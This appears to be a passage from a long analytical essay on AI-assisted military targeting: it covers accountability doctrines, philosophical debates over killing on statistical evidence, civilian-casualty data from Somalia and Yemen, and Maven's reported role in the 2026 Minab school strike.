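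Investigators may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. Scharf and Bazzy note that several programs and people can contribute to one attack, and that the software may have changed since the attack. If an army updates its system as often as Unit 8200 reportedly did in 2021, prosecutors would need the version that was running at the time.

Scharf and Bazzy propose adapting command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates. A commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, so prosecutors don't have to show that he intended them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". The duty to train subordinates would become a duty to test the software and correct its errors, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring it and being able to stop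 it. Punishment would still fall on people, who could include developers and procurement officers as well as military commanders.

This would make statistical evidence more useful to prosecutors. They can use an estimate that 10 per cent of a list is wrong to prove that a commander had been warned, though not that an officer knew a particular man was a civilian. But command responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software cannot form an intention, as Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge, and if the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. A programmer also lacks the authority over others that the doctrine usually requires.

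Scharf and Bazzy propose a second route to liability, based on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had helped supply the attackers with weapons, knowing they were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system could be accessories too. But Katanga helped a group that meant to attack civilians, whereas targeting staff may sincerely believe they are killing fighters. Their proposal would also cover people who did not know what they were enabling but should have, which goes further than Katanga's conviction.

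They prefer these adaptations to strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault and, in their view, require new treaty law. In the phone repairman's case, their approach would work best against the commander who set the threshold at 80, especially if he had seen an estimate of how many civilians scored above it. If his army had never made one, he could plead ignorance. Scharf and Bazzy answer that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information, so prosecutors could argue that he should have asked for an estimate.

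## Whether statistical evidence can justify killing a person

A strike can be legal under the law of war and still wrong the man it kills. The moral argument against proxy killing has four premises.

1. In war, a soldier may deliberately kill a person only if something about that person, such as what he is doing or the role he has taken on, makes him liable to be killed.
2. The soldier must have evidence of this that is about the person himself.
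3. A profile shows only that he belongs to a class in which many people are liable.
4. Belonging to such a class is not evidence about him in the required sense.

If all four are true, a profile alone cannot justify killing anyone.

A person is liable to be killed if he has lost his right not to be killed, so killing him would not wrong him. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), holds that people become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. A fighter who helps attack a village meets this condition, but someone who repairs the fighter's phone usually doesn't. On McMahan's view, a soldier defending his country against an unjust invasion isn't liable either, although the law allows the invaders to shoot him. So even a profile that perfectly identified members of an armed group would not establish whether they were liable.

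The first premise covers only people whom soldiers choose to kill. Most ethicists accept that soldiers are sometimes permitted to attack a legitimate target even if the attack kills bystanders, provided the harm to them is unintended and proportionate. An army that kills the phone repairman by mistake cannot use this defence, because he was the person it aimed at.

The second premise is needed because a man can be liable even if the attacker has no idea that he is. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a jury that cannot agree, flips a coin and convicts. The jury acts unjustly even if the defendant is guilty. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) applies a similar standard to war. In one of its examples, a combatant concludes that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The combatant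 is right, but only by luck, because the organisation also treats fighters.

The claims about profiles are harder to defend, and they depend on whether bare statistics can be evidence about an individual, which legal philosophers have long disputed.

### Gatecrashers, cabs and pellets

In *The Probable and the Provable*, L. J. Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom 499 had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission money. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, and civil courts require only that a claim be more probable than not, so it seems he should lose. Cohen thought this manifestly unjust. He added that the organisers could win the same case against everyone present and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid.

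A higher probability does not remove the problem. In one of Thomson's cases, two men, Tice and Simonson, independently shoot at a third, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. One pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell who fired it, but there is a 95 per cent chance that it was Tice. In a survey that Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with a probability of 95 per cent or less. Yet most people would be uncomfortable convicting Tice of murder on this evidence.

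Thomson thinks statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. Suppose a cab forces a driver off the road at night, and all anyone knows is that Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town. If a witness says the cab looked red to her, its being red would explain why. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening which became a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them was weaving across the road. The company's share of the cabs neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson calls evidence with a suitable causal link "individualised". She accepts that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, but thinks a jury that convicts on a statistic alone is right only by luck.

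*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) replaces the causal link with a counterfactual one. It calls a belief "sensitive" if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. In its version of the stadium case, only ten of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets. A court that convicts a spectator named John on this basis would also have convicted him if he had bought a ticket. A video of John climbing the fence is different, because there would probably be no such video if he had bought a ticket.

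The same distinction appears outside the law. Someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know that it has lost, though it would be sensible to bet that it has. If he reads in a newspaper that a different ticket won, he does know, even though newspapers occasionally misprint the winning numbers.

### A score of 95

Suppose the phone repairman scores 95 out of 100, and that 95 in every 100 people with this score are fighters. Armies rarely have such a reliable scale, but this assumption makes the probability the same as in Tice's case.

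But a profile usually contains more than a count of pellets or cabs. If the repairman belongs to the group, that may be why he calls the four suspects and spends nights near its building. On Thomson's account, the calls and the nights could then be individualised evidence, though perhaps weak. His age, clan and place of birth could not, because joining an armed group doesn't change them. An officer who sees only a score of 95 cannot tell whether it comes mainly from a man's calls or mainly from his clan.

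The evidence must also be causally linked to the fact it is used to prove. The driver in Thomson's example saw a cab, which is individualised evidence that a cab caused the accident, but not that the cab was red. Likewise, the repairman's calls are good evidence that he is in contact with the suspects, but they don't show whether he fights alongside them or repairs their phones.

The sensitivity test also gives mixed results. In the worked example of a million adults, the software flagged only 1 per cent of civilians, so many of the fighters it flagged would probably not have been flagged if they had never joined. The stadium statistics would have supported convicting John whether or not he was guilty. But if the repairman were not a member, he would still repair phones, and his record would look much the same. The belief that he is a fighter is therefore insensitive, and the officer could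 discover this only by asking what the man does for a living.

Michael Pardo argues that the law should care about "safety" rather than sensitivity, where safety is roughly a matter of whether a belief could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply to him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. The repairman's case seems to fail both tests, since a method that lists men for phoning suspects could easily list a tradesman.

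A profile can therefore provide evidence about the individual, but the officer can't determine from the score alone whether it does. He would have to examine what produced the score and whether something else explains it, and he would then be relying on more than the score.

A profile can also support a general accusation more strongly than a specific one. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 1 per cent of people have a previous conviction. Among people who have committed some burglary, 74 per cent have one, but the probability that the person who committed a particular burglary has one is 40 per cent. A previous conviction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 74 for the general accusation and 40 for the specific one.

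A profile might be reasonable evidence that a man has helped an armed group at some point, but much weaker evidence that he is helping it tonight. This is a problem for attacks on civilians who take part in fighting only occasionally. It is less of a problem when the question is whether someone has a lasting role as a fighter, because that doesn't depend on what he is doing at a particular moment.

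### Is all evidence statistical?

A critic can argue that trusting a witness also means generalising from past cases. Enoch and colleagues compare an eyewitness who is right 70 per cent of the time with evidence that one company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. The chance of wrongly blaming the company is the same, yet courts generally rely on the witness and not on the market share.

Thomson is willing to grant that confidence in any causal claim may ultimately rest on statistics. If a witness often mistakes other colours for red in similar conditions, her report that a cab looked red deserves less weight. But her track record helps a jury judge whether the cab's colour caused her report, while the company's share of the cabs doesn't bear on any such causal claim. Statistics can also be individualised evidence if they point to a cause. Thomson's example is an employer whose workforce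 has a very different racial composition from the local population. The difference suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer rejected a particular applicant.

A defender of profiling can use that concession. If engineers could show that the repairman's calls follow a pattern that only coordinating attacks would produce, the statistics would support a causal claim about him, and the argument against proxy killing would be much weaker. But a score based only on how often similar people were fighters doesn't support such a claim.

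People also tend to react differently to mistakes in the two kinds of evidence. As Enoch and colleagues point out, drawing on the philosopher Martin Smith, a false eyewitness report calls for an explanation. Nobody is surprised when an inference from a 70 per cent market share is wrong, because everyone expected it to be wrong about three times in ten. An army that kills people who score 95 could similarly dismiss each dead civilian as one of the expected five in 100. Its engineers could still investigate why the software gave a civilian such a high score, but the error rate itself would give them no reason to.

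### Uniforms

If killing someone as a member of a class is wrong, shooting at a column of enemy infantry looks wrong too. The gunner doesn't know whether a particular man is a cook, a conscript who has never fired his rifle, or someone planning to desert that night. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) criticizes algorithmic killing but accepts that armies have always used signs such as uniforms to classify enemies.

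Part of the answer is that a uniform better satisfies the legal philosophers' tests. A soldier wears it because he is a soldier, and would normally wear something else if he were not. More importantly, it is a public sign that he has adopted, knowing that the enemy will treat it as grounds for attack and that he can stop the attack by surrendering. A correlation, by contrast, is something analysts have found in other people's records. The repairman doesn't know that changing his SIM card has become a sign of membership, so he has no reason to avoid it and no way to correct the impression.

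A conscript who would go to prison for refusing to wear a uniform has not freely adopted it, but he still knows that the enemy will take it as a sign that he is a soldier. McMahan's deeper objection would be that a uniform shows that a man is a soldier without showing that he is fighting for an unjust cause. It is much better evidence of legal status than of moral liability, and a profile of an armed group's members has the same limitation.

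Defenders of profiling can also point out that members of armed groups often leave off uniforms to hide among civilians. They can argue that it would be perverse to let fighters benefit from this by forbidding their opponents to look for other signs. That is fair as far as the fighters are concerned, and they can hardly object if an army uses phone records to find them. But civilians didn't choose those tactics, and an army that substitutes a profile for the missing uniform makes civilians who resemble fighters bear the consequences of the fighters' decision to hide.

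### If the profile makes fewer mistakes

The hardest case for opponents of proxy killing is a profile that is more accurate than the soldiers it replaces. Suppose 10 in every 100 people soldiers kill when judging by eye are civilians, and the profile would reduce this to 5. If the army would kill the same number of people either way, more civilians would die if it refused to use the profile. Whether any real system is this accurate is an empirical question.

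Enoch and colleagues raise this problem against their own theory. They ask readers to choose the legal system under which their children will live. One convicts only when its courts know that the accused is guilty. The other has less respectable grounds for its verdicts but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They argue that choosing the first would be "epistemological fetishism", and they restate the point in a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* If they are right, opponents of proxy killing cannot base their case on the quality of the evidence when lives are at stake.

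A parent choosing between two armies might reason in the same way, but he would need to know how likely his child was to be killed, not just what share of the dead were civilians. Suppose one army relies on witnesses and kills 100 people, 10 of them civilians. The other relies on profiles and kills 10,000, including 500 civilians. The second army has half the error rate but kills 50 times as many civilians. The argument from accuracy therefore works only if profiling replaces worse judgements without adding many new targets.

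Enoch and colleagues still oppose convictions on bare statistics in most cases, but for a practical reason. If 98 per cent of the crowd have climbed the fence and the court will convict John on that basis, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. A man in a town controlled by an armed group could be in a similar position. If his brother, his address and his customers have already put him on the target list, staying out of the fighting will not protect him, and joining might get him a weapon and somewhere to hide. He would have more incentive to remain a civilian if the profile gave most weight to things that only fighters do. For that incentive to work, people would also have to understand roughly why the army attacks someone, which secrecy makes difficult.

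In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French raises another objection to comparing error rates. She argues that the kind of mistakes a system makes matters morally. A medical triage system that made fewer errors than human medics but consistently underestimated the survival chances of one race would be unethical to use. By the same reasoning, a profile with few errors could be unjust if nearly all of them fell on one clan. French also describes an experiment in which a classifier often told wolves from huskies correctly, but only by checking for snow in the background.

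As an example of human judgement at its best, she describes an American colonel in Somalia who refused to fire on three enemy tanks, although their turrets were turning towards his troops and his subordinates were begging for permission to shoot. The hatches opened and children climbed out, who had been playing in the abandoned tanks. One story cannot show that people are more accurate than software. But the colonel may have acted on an instinct he couldn't explain, which suggests that an opponent of profiling should be careful about demanding explicit reasons for every decision, especially a decision not to kill.

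### Who may impose the remaining risk?

Even if a profile is accurate, somebody has to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian is acceptable. Thomson argues that the certainty people need depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who says there is cold chicken in the fridge can rely on having put it there that morning, but if another person would suffer a terrible loss if it were missing, he ought to get up and look. She would also count the harm from failing to act, which in war includes the deaths of people a real fighter would go on to kill.

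In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the victim was innocent. On this view, killing the repairman is less serious if his score is 95 than if it is 60, though it still wrongs him if he is a civilian. Adil Haque, in *Law and Morality at War* (2017), holds that a soldier needs a reasonable belief that his target is a combatant, and may have to accept some risk to himself to spare civilians.

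These views can allow killing on statistical evidence in an emergency. Suppose reliable software puts the chance that an approaching driver is carrying a bomb at 95 per cent, and he will reach a crowded hospital in ten seconds. If there is no other way to stop or check him, sparing him also puts innocent lives at risk. When the suspect is asleep at home and the army can wait, much of the 5 per cent risk of killing an innocent person comes from the decision not to investigate.

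Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that such decisions can be blameworthy even when nobody meant to kill a civilian. A person may fail to realize that his action will harm someone because he cares too little about the people it could affect. They propose that armed forces adopt a principle of the moral equality of non-combatants when deciding how much risk is acceptable. An army could apply this principle by asking whether it would accept a 5 per cent error rate if it were screening its own citizens.

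### Dignity

The dignity argument would apply even to a profile that never made a mistake. Renic and Schwarz direct it mainly at autonomous weapons but extend it to killing with AI more broadly. They argue that such systems break a person down into data and reassemble him as a member of an enemy category, and that he cannot find out how this happened or contest it. They also think the process damages the people who carry it out. Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, they argue that people lose their inhibitions against violence when an authority approves it, when routine removes occasions for doubt, and when they stop seeing their victims as human.

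Their examples include the American use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam, and a drone programme in which, according to an intelligence source, a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". They also discuss the Nazi system of classifying concentration camp prisoners, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

Renic and Schwarz object mainly to how a target is chosen, not to the distance of the killing or what the missile does to his body. Their objection would be much the same if soldiers walked into the repairman's shop and shot him because of his score. It does not depend entirely on scale, since an army can reduce even a single person to data. But scale makes the damage to the attackers more likely, because an officer who approves dozens of names a day has less opportunity to think about any of them than one who approves a name a year.

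The main objection is to profiling, though Renic and Schwarz do not condemn all classification. They accept that military organisation and the laws of war are themselves systematic. They object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation for killing become paramount. The line between this and ordinary military organisation is unclear, since an artillery crew firing at a position also knows nothing about the individuals there.

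Kevin Jon Heller replies that autonomous weapons decide nothing, because they only carry out targeting rules that people have given them. Renic and Schwarz consider this true but incomplete, since engineers train machine-learning systems on examples rather than writing every rule. They concede that people often fail to show restraint too, but argue that a person can recognise a reason to stop and the machine cannot.

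That answer is weaker against decision-support systems, because an officer still has this capacity. If his approval is a real decision, he can still treat the repairman as a person, even though software brought the man to his attention. If his approval is a formality, the repairman is hardly better off than he would be with an autonomous weapon. The dignity argument therefore supports requiring real human review more clearly than it supports banning profiling. Accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of a more respectful process would also be hard to justify.

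## Whether algorithmic targeting reduces civilian deaths

Armies that use targeting software, and the firms that sell it, say it protects civilians. They reason that attackers often kill the wrong people for lack of information, so better data should reduce these mistakes. John Thorne, a US Air Force officer, made this case in *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020). He expected AI to help soldiers identify targets and to help analysts predict how many bystanders an attack would harm.

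Thorne took examples from Lucas Kunce, a Marine who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team mistook a civilian holding a shoe for a man throwing a grenade, and one of his Marines killed a young girl in a car that the unit believed was a bomb. Kunce thought AI tools might prevent such mistakes. In both cases the Marines misjudged something in front of them, and a better camera or image-recognition program might have corrected them. But no camera can show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so the examples do little to support profiling.

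The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven software, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

The most direct test would compare civilian deaths per strike before and after an army adopts the software, while its rules for opening fire and the kind of war it is fighting stay the same. If an army adopts software in the same month that it first allows attacks on family homes, deaths will probably rise however good the software is. Total civilian deaths matter too, because an army that makes each strike safer can still kill more civilians by carrying out more strikes.

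### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to such a test is an analysis of American strikes in Somalia that The Intercept and Airwars published on 18 November 2026. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The arrival date, December 2017, comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays Airwars's counts. The last row of the table gives deaths per strike.

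| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

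The higher rate could also be partly due to chance. The two rates correspond to about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they also don't show that Maven increased harm. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the 153 strikes may include many in which Maven played no part. Shabibi says this lack of disclosure makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

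The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it used private contractors more.

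Amnesty International's counts help separate the effect of the rule change from that of Maven. Amnesty recorded 34 American strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. Both counts average nearly four a month, so the pace rose sharply when the rules changed and barely moved in Maven's first year. It rose sharply again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months, but by then Maven had been in Somalia for more than a year.

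Shabibi's "before" period therefore also contains about nine months of strikes under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after Maven arrived would be cleaner, but it would leave even fewer strikes to analyze.

A different baseline can reverse the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars' totals by presidency. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, there were 67 confirmed and alleged American actions in Somalia and at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, or 0.88 per action. Trump's first term had 276 actions and at least 134 deaths, or 0.49 per action. Someone could credit Maven with this drop, but Trump took office almost a year before the software arrived.

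The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that monitors may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, because several forces operate in Somalia and the United States has a history of passing off its covert strikes as someone else's. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the minimum civilian toll since 2007 at 91, counting only declared or likely American actions. The two periods in Shabibi's analysis alone total 104, so he apparently used a wider definition.

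The military's own figures would be no better as a test. US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of airstrikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, although its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 (The Intercept, 2020). The two it accepted were a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. The command first announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and it took a year to correct this (The Intercept, 2019). An analyst relying on such records would find almost no civilian deaths with or without Maven.

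Even a clear result from Somalia would be weak evidence about proxy killing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026; Airwars version) focuses on computer vision, which detects vehicles and people in video, though the programme it describes also aimed to analyse people's daily patterns. Manson reports that the early models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. It is unclear whether those figures apply to Somalia, since drone footage from there had supplied the first training data.

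Better detection does not necessarily protect civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends were killed and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but this led to a fatal mistake about who was in it that the commander could not have made without noticing the vehicle.

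### Two campaigns in Yemen

American strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, show how much civilian deaths can vary between campaigns against the same enemy in the same country. Under Joe Biden, the United States and Britain bombed Houthi targets from January 2024 to January 2025 in response to attacks on shipping. Trump began a new campaign on 15 March 2025 and ended it on 6 May. The Yemen Data Project, which monitors air raids there, counted 339 American strikes in those 53 days, more than in the whole earlier campaign. It recorded at least 238 civilian deaths, compared with 21 under Biden, or about 80 times as many per day.

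New software is unlikely to explain most of this difference, because the campaigns were less than two months apart and Maven had entered service years earlier, though the public record does not show which strikes used AI. Their aims differed much more clearly. According to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, an entry in Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, the 2025 campaign expressly aimed to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation.

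Two attacks also account for much of the toll in Yemen in 2025. One hit the fuel port at Ras Isa, where the Yemen Data Project counted 84 civilian deaths, and the other hit a detention centre for migrants. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports the official admission about these attacks. The Pentagon's total for Yemen that year is 153 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so on its own figures the two attacks caused more than nine in ten of them. An army does not choose a fuel port by scoring people's phone records, so a better profile of Houthi members would not have prevented the deaths at Ras Isa.

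Independent counts of civilians killed in the campaign vary widely. Airwars counted at least 224, according to Middle East Eye, and the Costs of War Project at Brown University counted 208. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded 131 civilians and 384 Houthi fighters killed, according to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*.

ACLED also counted 461 strikes where the Yemen Data Project counted 339. The Yemen Data Project treats everything that hits one location within about an hour as a single strike, and other monitors may divide attacks differently. Civilian deaths per strike come to 0.70 in the Yemen Data Project's figures and 0.28 in ACLED's. A study that used one source for the years before an army adopted AI and another for the years after could easily find a large effect that did not exist.

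### Four causes of civilian deaths

Gaza is harder to interpret than either case because the Israeli military expanded its use of software and relaxed other limits within the same few weeks. *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay by Lucy Suchman for the scholarly society 4S, discusses earlier reporting on Gospel, the system that proposes buildings as targets. In that reporting, Israeli intelligence sources said the military was producing targets faster and had loosened its rules for authorising the bombing of non-military targets.

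At least four things can raise the number of civilians an army kills in such a war:

1. It attacks people it has wrongly identified as fighters.
2. It attacks more targets each day.
3. It permits more civilian deaths in each attack.
4. It chooses weapons and places that put more bystanders at risk.

A simple formula shows how these combine. If an army attacks *N* people, a share *p* of them really are fighters, and each attack kills *b* bystanders on average, then

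civilian deaths = *N* × (1 − *p* + *b*)

The profile affects *p*. The permitted number of deaths, the weapon and the place all affect *b*.

More accurate profiling prevents a larger share of civilian deaths when an army is already careful about bystanders. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people from a list that is 90 per cent correct, and each attack kills five bystanders. It kills 100 misidentified people and 5,000 bystanders. Removing the 100 wrong names would still leave 4,500 civilian deaths from the other 900 attacks. If the army instead waits until each target is away from other people, so that only one attack in ten kills a bystander, the same list leads to 200 civilian deaths, and removing the wrong names would prevent more than half of them.

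The same arithmetic shows why we cannot infer a list's accuracy from a death toll. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that, as of May 2025, 83 per cent of the people Israeli forces had killed in Gaza were civilians. That figure is compatible with the claim that 90 per cent of the names on Lavender's list were correct, because in the first example above, which assumes the same accuracy, 85 per cent of the dead are civilians. But if only half the names were correct and each attack killed two bystanders, 83 per cent of the dead would also be civilians. Many people in Gaza died in attacks that had nothing to do with a list of names, so the real calculation would be more complicated.

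The profile directly explains only the deaths of misidentified people, and those who set the threshold and those who skipped the checks are also responsible for these deaths. It also helps explain the number of targets, because without software the Israeli military would probably have had far fewer names of junior militants to attack. But commanders still decided to attack low-ranking men, and an army could instead use the same list to choose whose calls to monitor.

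Commanders also set the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and the limits that Abraham's sources described would have led to many civilian deaths even if every name on the list had been correct. The limits allowed far more deaths because they applied to a list of thousands of men rather than to a few dozen senior commanders.

The choice of weapon and place had a similar effect. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, which relays Abraham's investigation, says that the military attacked alleged militants in their homes with unguided bombs. Algorithmic profiling does not require an army to attack homes or use unguided bombs, but tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?" made attacks on homes easier. That is a good reason to assess all the tools together, not only the one that ranks people.

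Armies made such choices before they had profiling software. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism of 884 American and coalition air operations in those countries between 2007 and May 2025. The organisation linked civilian casualties to the rules on who could authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders could accept. Night attacks caused the largest share of these casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on protecting civilians, said targets can be easier to find at night because they are at home, where their children and other relatives are likely to be too.

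A defender of the software could fairly use all this to argue that critics blame the algorithm for decisions that generals made. Some critics would partly agree. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that using AI in targeting helps to exonerate those who pursue "forever wars" for political reasons. But the defender's argument also weakens the claim that the software saves lives. If most of the dead are bystanders, a more accurate list can prevent only a small share of the deaths, and even that benefit may be lost if the army uses the list to attack more people.

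To measure what the profile itself contributes, investigators would have to sample strikes, identify each intended target, and establish whether that person was a fighter. They would also need to know whether software had proposed the target, which strike records often do not show.

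## Whether armed forces are making it standard practice

A practice becomes normal when nobody has to justify it any more. An army may first attack people based on a profile in an emergency, then do it again because it seemed to work, and finally do it because staff courses teach it. Four tests help show how far an armed force has moved towards treating such attacks as normal.

1. Repeated use. The force relies on the software in several campaigns, or throughout a long one, and not just in a single crisis.
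2. A place in written guidance, training and budgets. Manuals describe the software, courses teach it, and the force pays for it every year.
3. No special authority. Ordinary staff can use it without asking a senior commander for an exception.
4. No reasons demanded afterwards. When an attack kills the wrong people, nobody with power over the force insists on knowing why it trusted the software.

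The evidence of adoption differs greatly between software that finds objects and sites, such as missile launchers and command posts, and software that scores how likely people are to belong to an armed group. Most of the public evidence concerns the first kind and can easily be mistaken for evidence about profiling people.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The American military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of the Project Maven software that American forces used in Somalia. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture that staff can use to plan and coordinate attacks. Raw intelligence now passes through Maven before the later stages of review.

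In a Palantir video in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated software that identifies possible military targets and moves them into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. Stanley said that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems, moving the detections around by hand. Lyngaas uses the video as a source in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

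Lyngaas writes that the American military has used AI more in this war than in any before it. Several sources familiar with the operations told him that tools such as Claude, a language model made by the American firm Anthropic, had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on such uses.

Officials told Bloomberg that in past conflicts staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once and planners had chosen targets before the war began.

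US Central Command did not improvise this capacity for Iran. General Michael Kurilla, who headed the command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said it had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system and improving it daily.

None of these accounts describes Maven or Claude ranking Iranians by how likely they were to be fighters. American planners also had less need for such a ranking than an army fighting guerrillas, because Iran's armed forces have bases, ranks and uniforms. Software did help to kill individuals. *The hyperwar is here* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) reports that American and Israeli intelligence agencies combined hacked surveillance feeds, communications data and long-term analysis of behaviour to locate Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, whom the attackers killed on 28 February.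 The agencies used the data to find a man they had already identified, not to decide whether he belonged to a target group.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had carried out the attack.

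Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. JURIST's *UN decries missile attack on Iran elementary school in emergency debate* (2026) gave a figure of at least 170 people, and Iranian state media claimed at least 168 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that the general prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. UN investigators, quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN investigators find evidence of likely US war crimes in Iran*, also give more than 150, with about 120 children. The later figures are close to one another, though they may share Iranian official sources.

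The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the building as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

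The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command had used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to Middle East Eye. The newspaper also found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The Pentagon's full report might explain the difference.

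A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September 2026. It found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

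It was not clear at first whether AI had any part in the mistake. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said it did. They said the site went into Maven with other potential targets, under its old classification, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They did not say that the software had mistaken a school for a barracks. They said some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not clearly explain why staff expected this.

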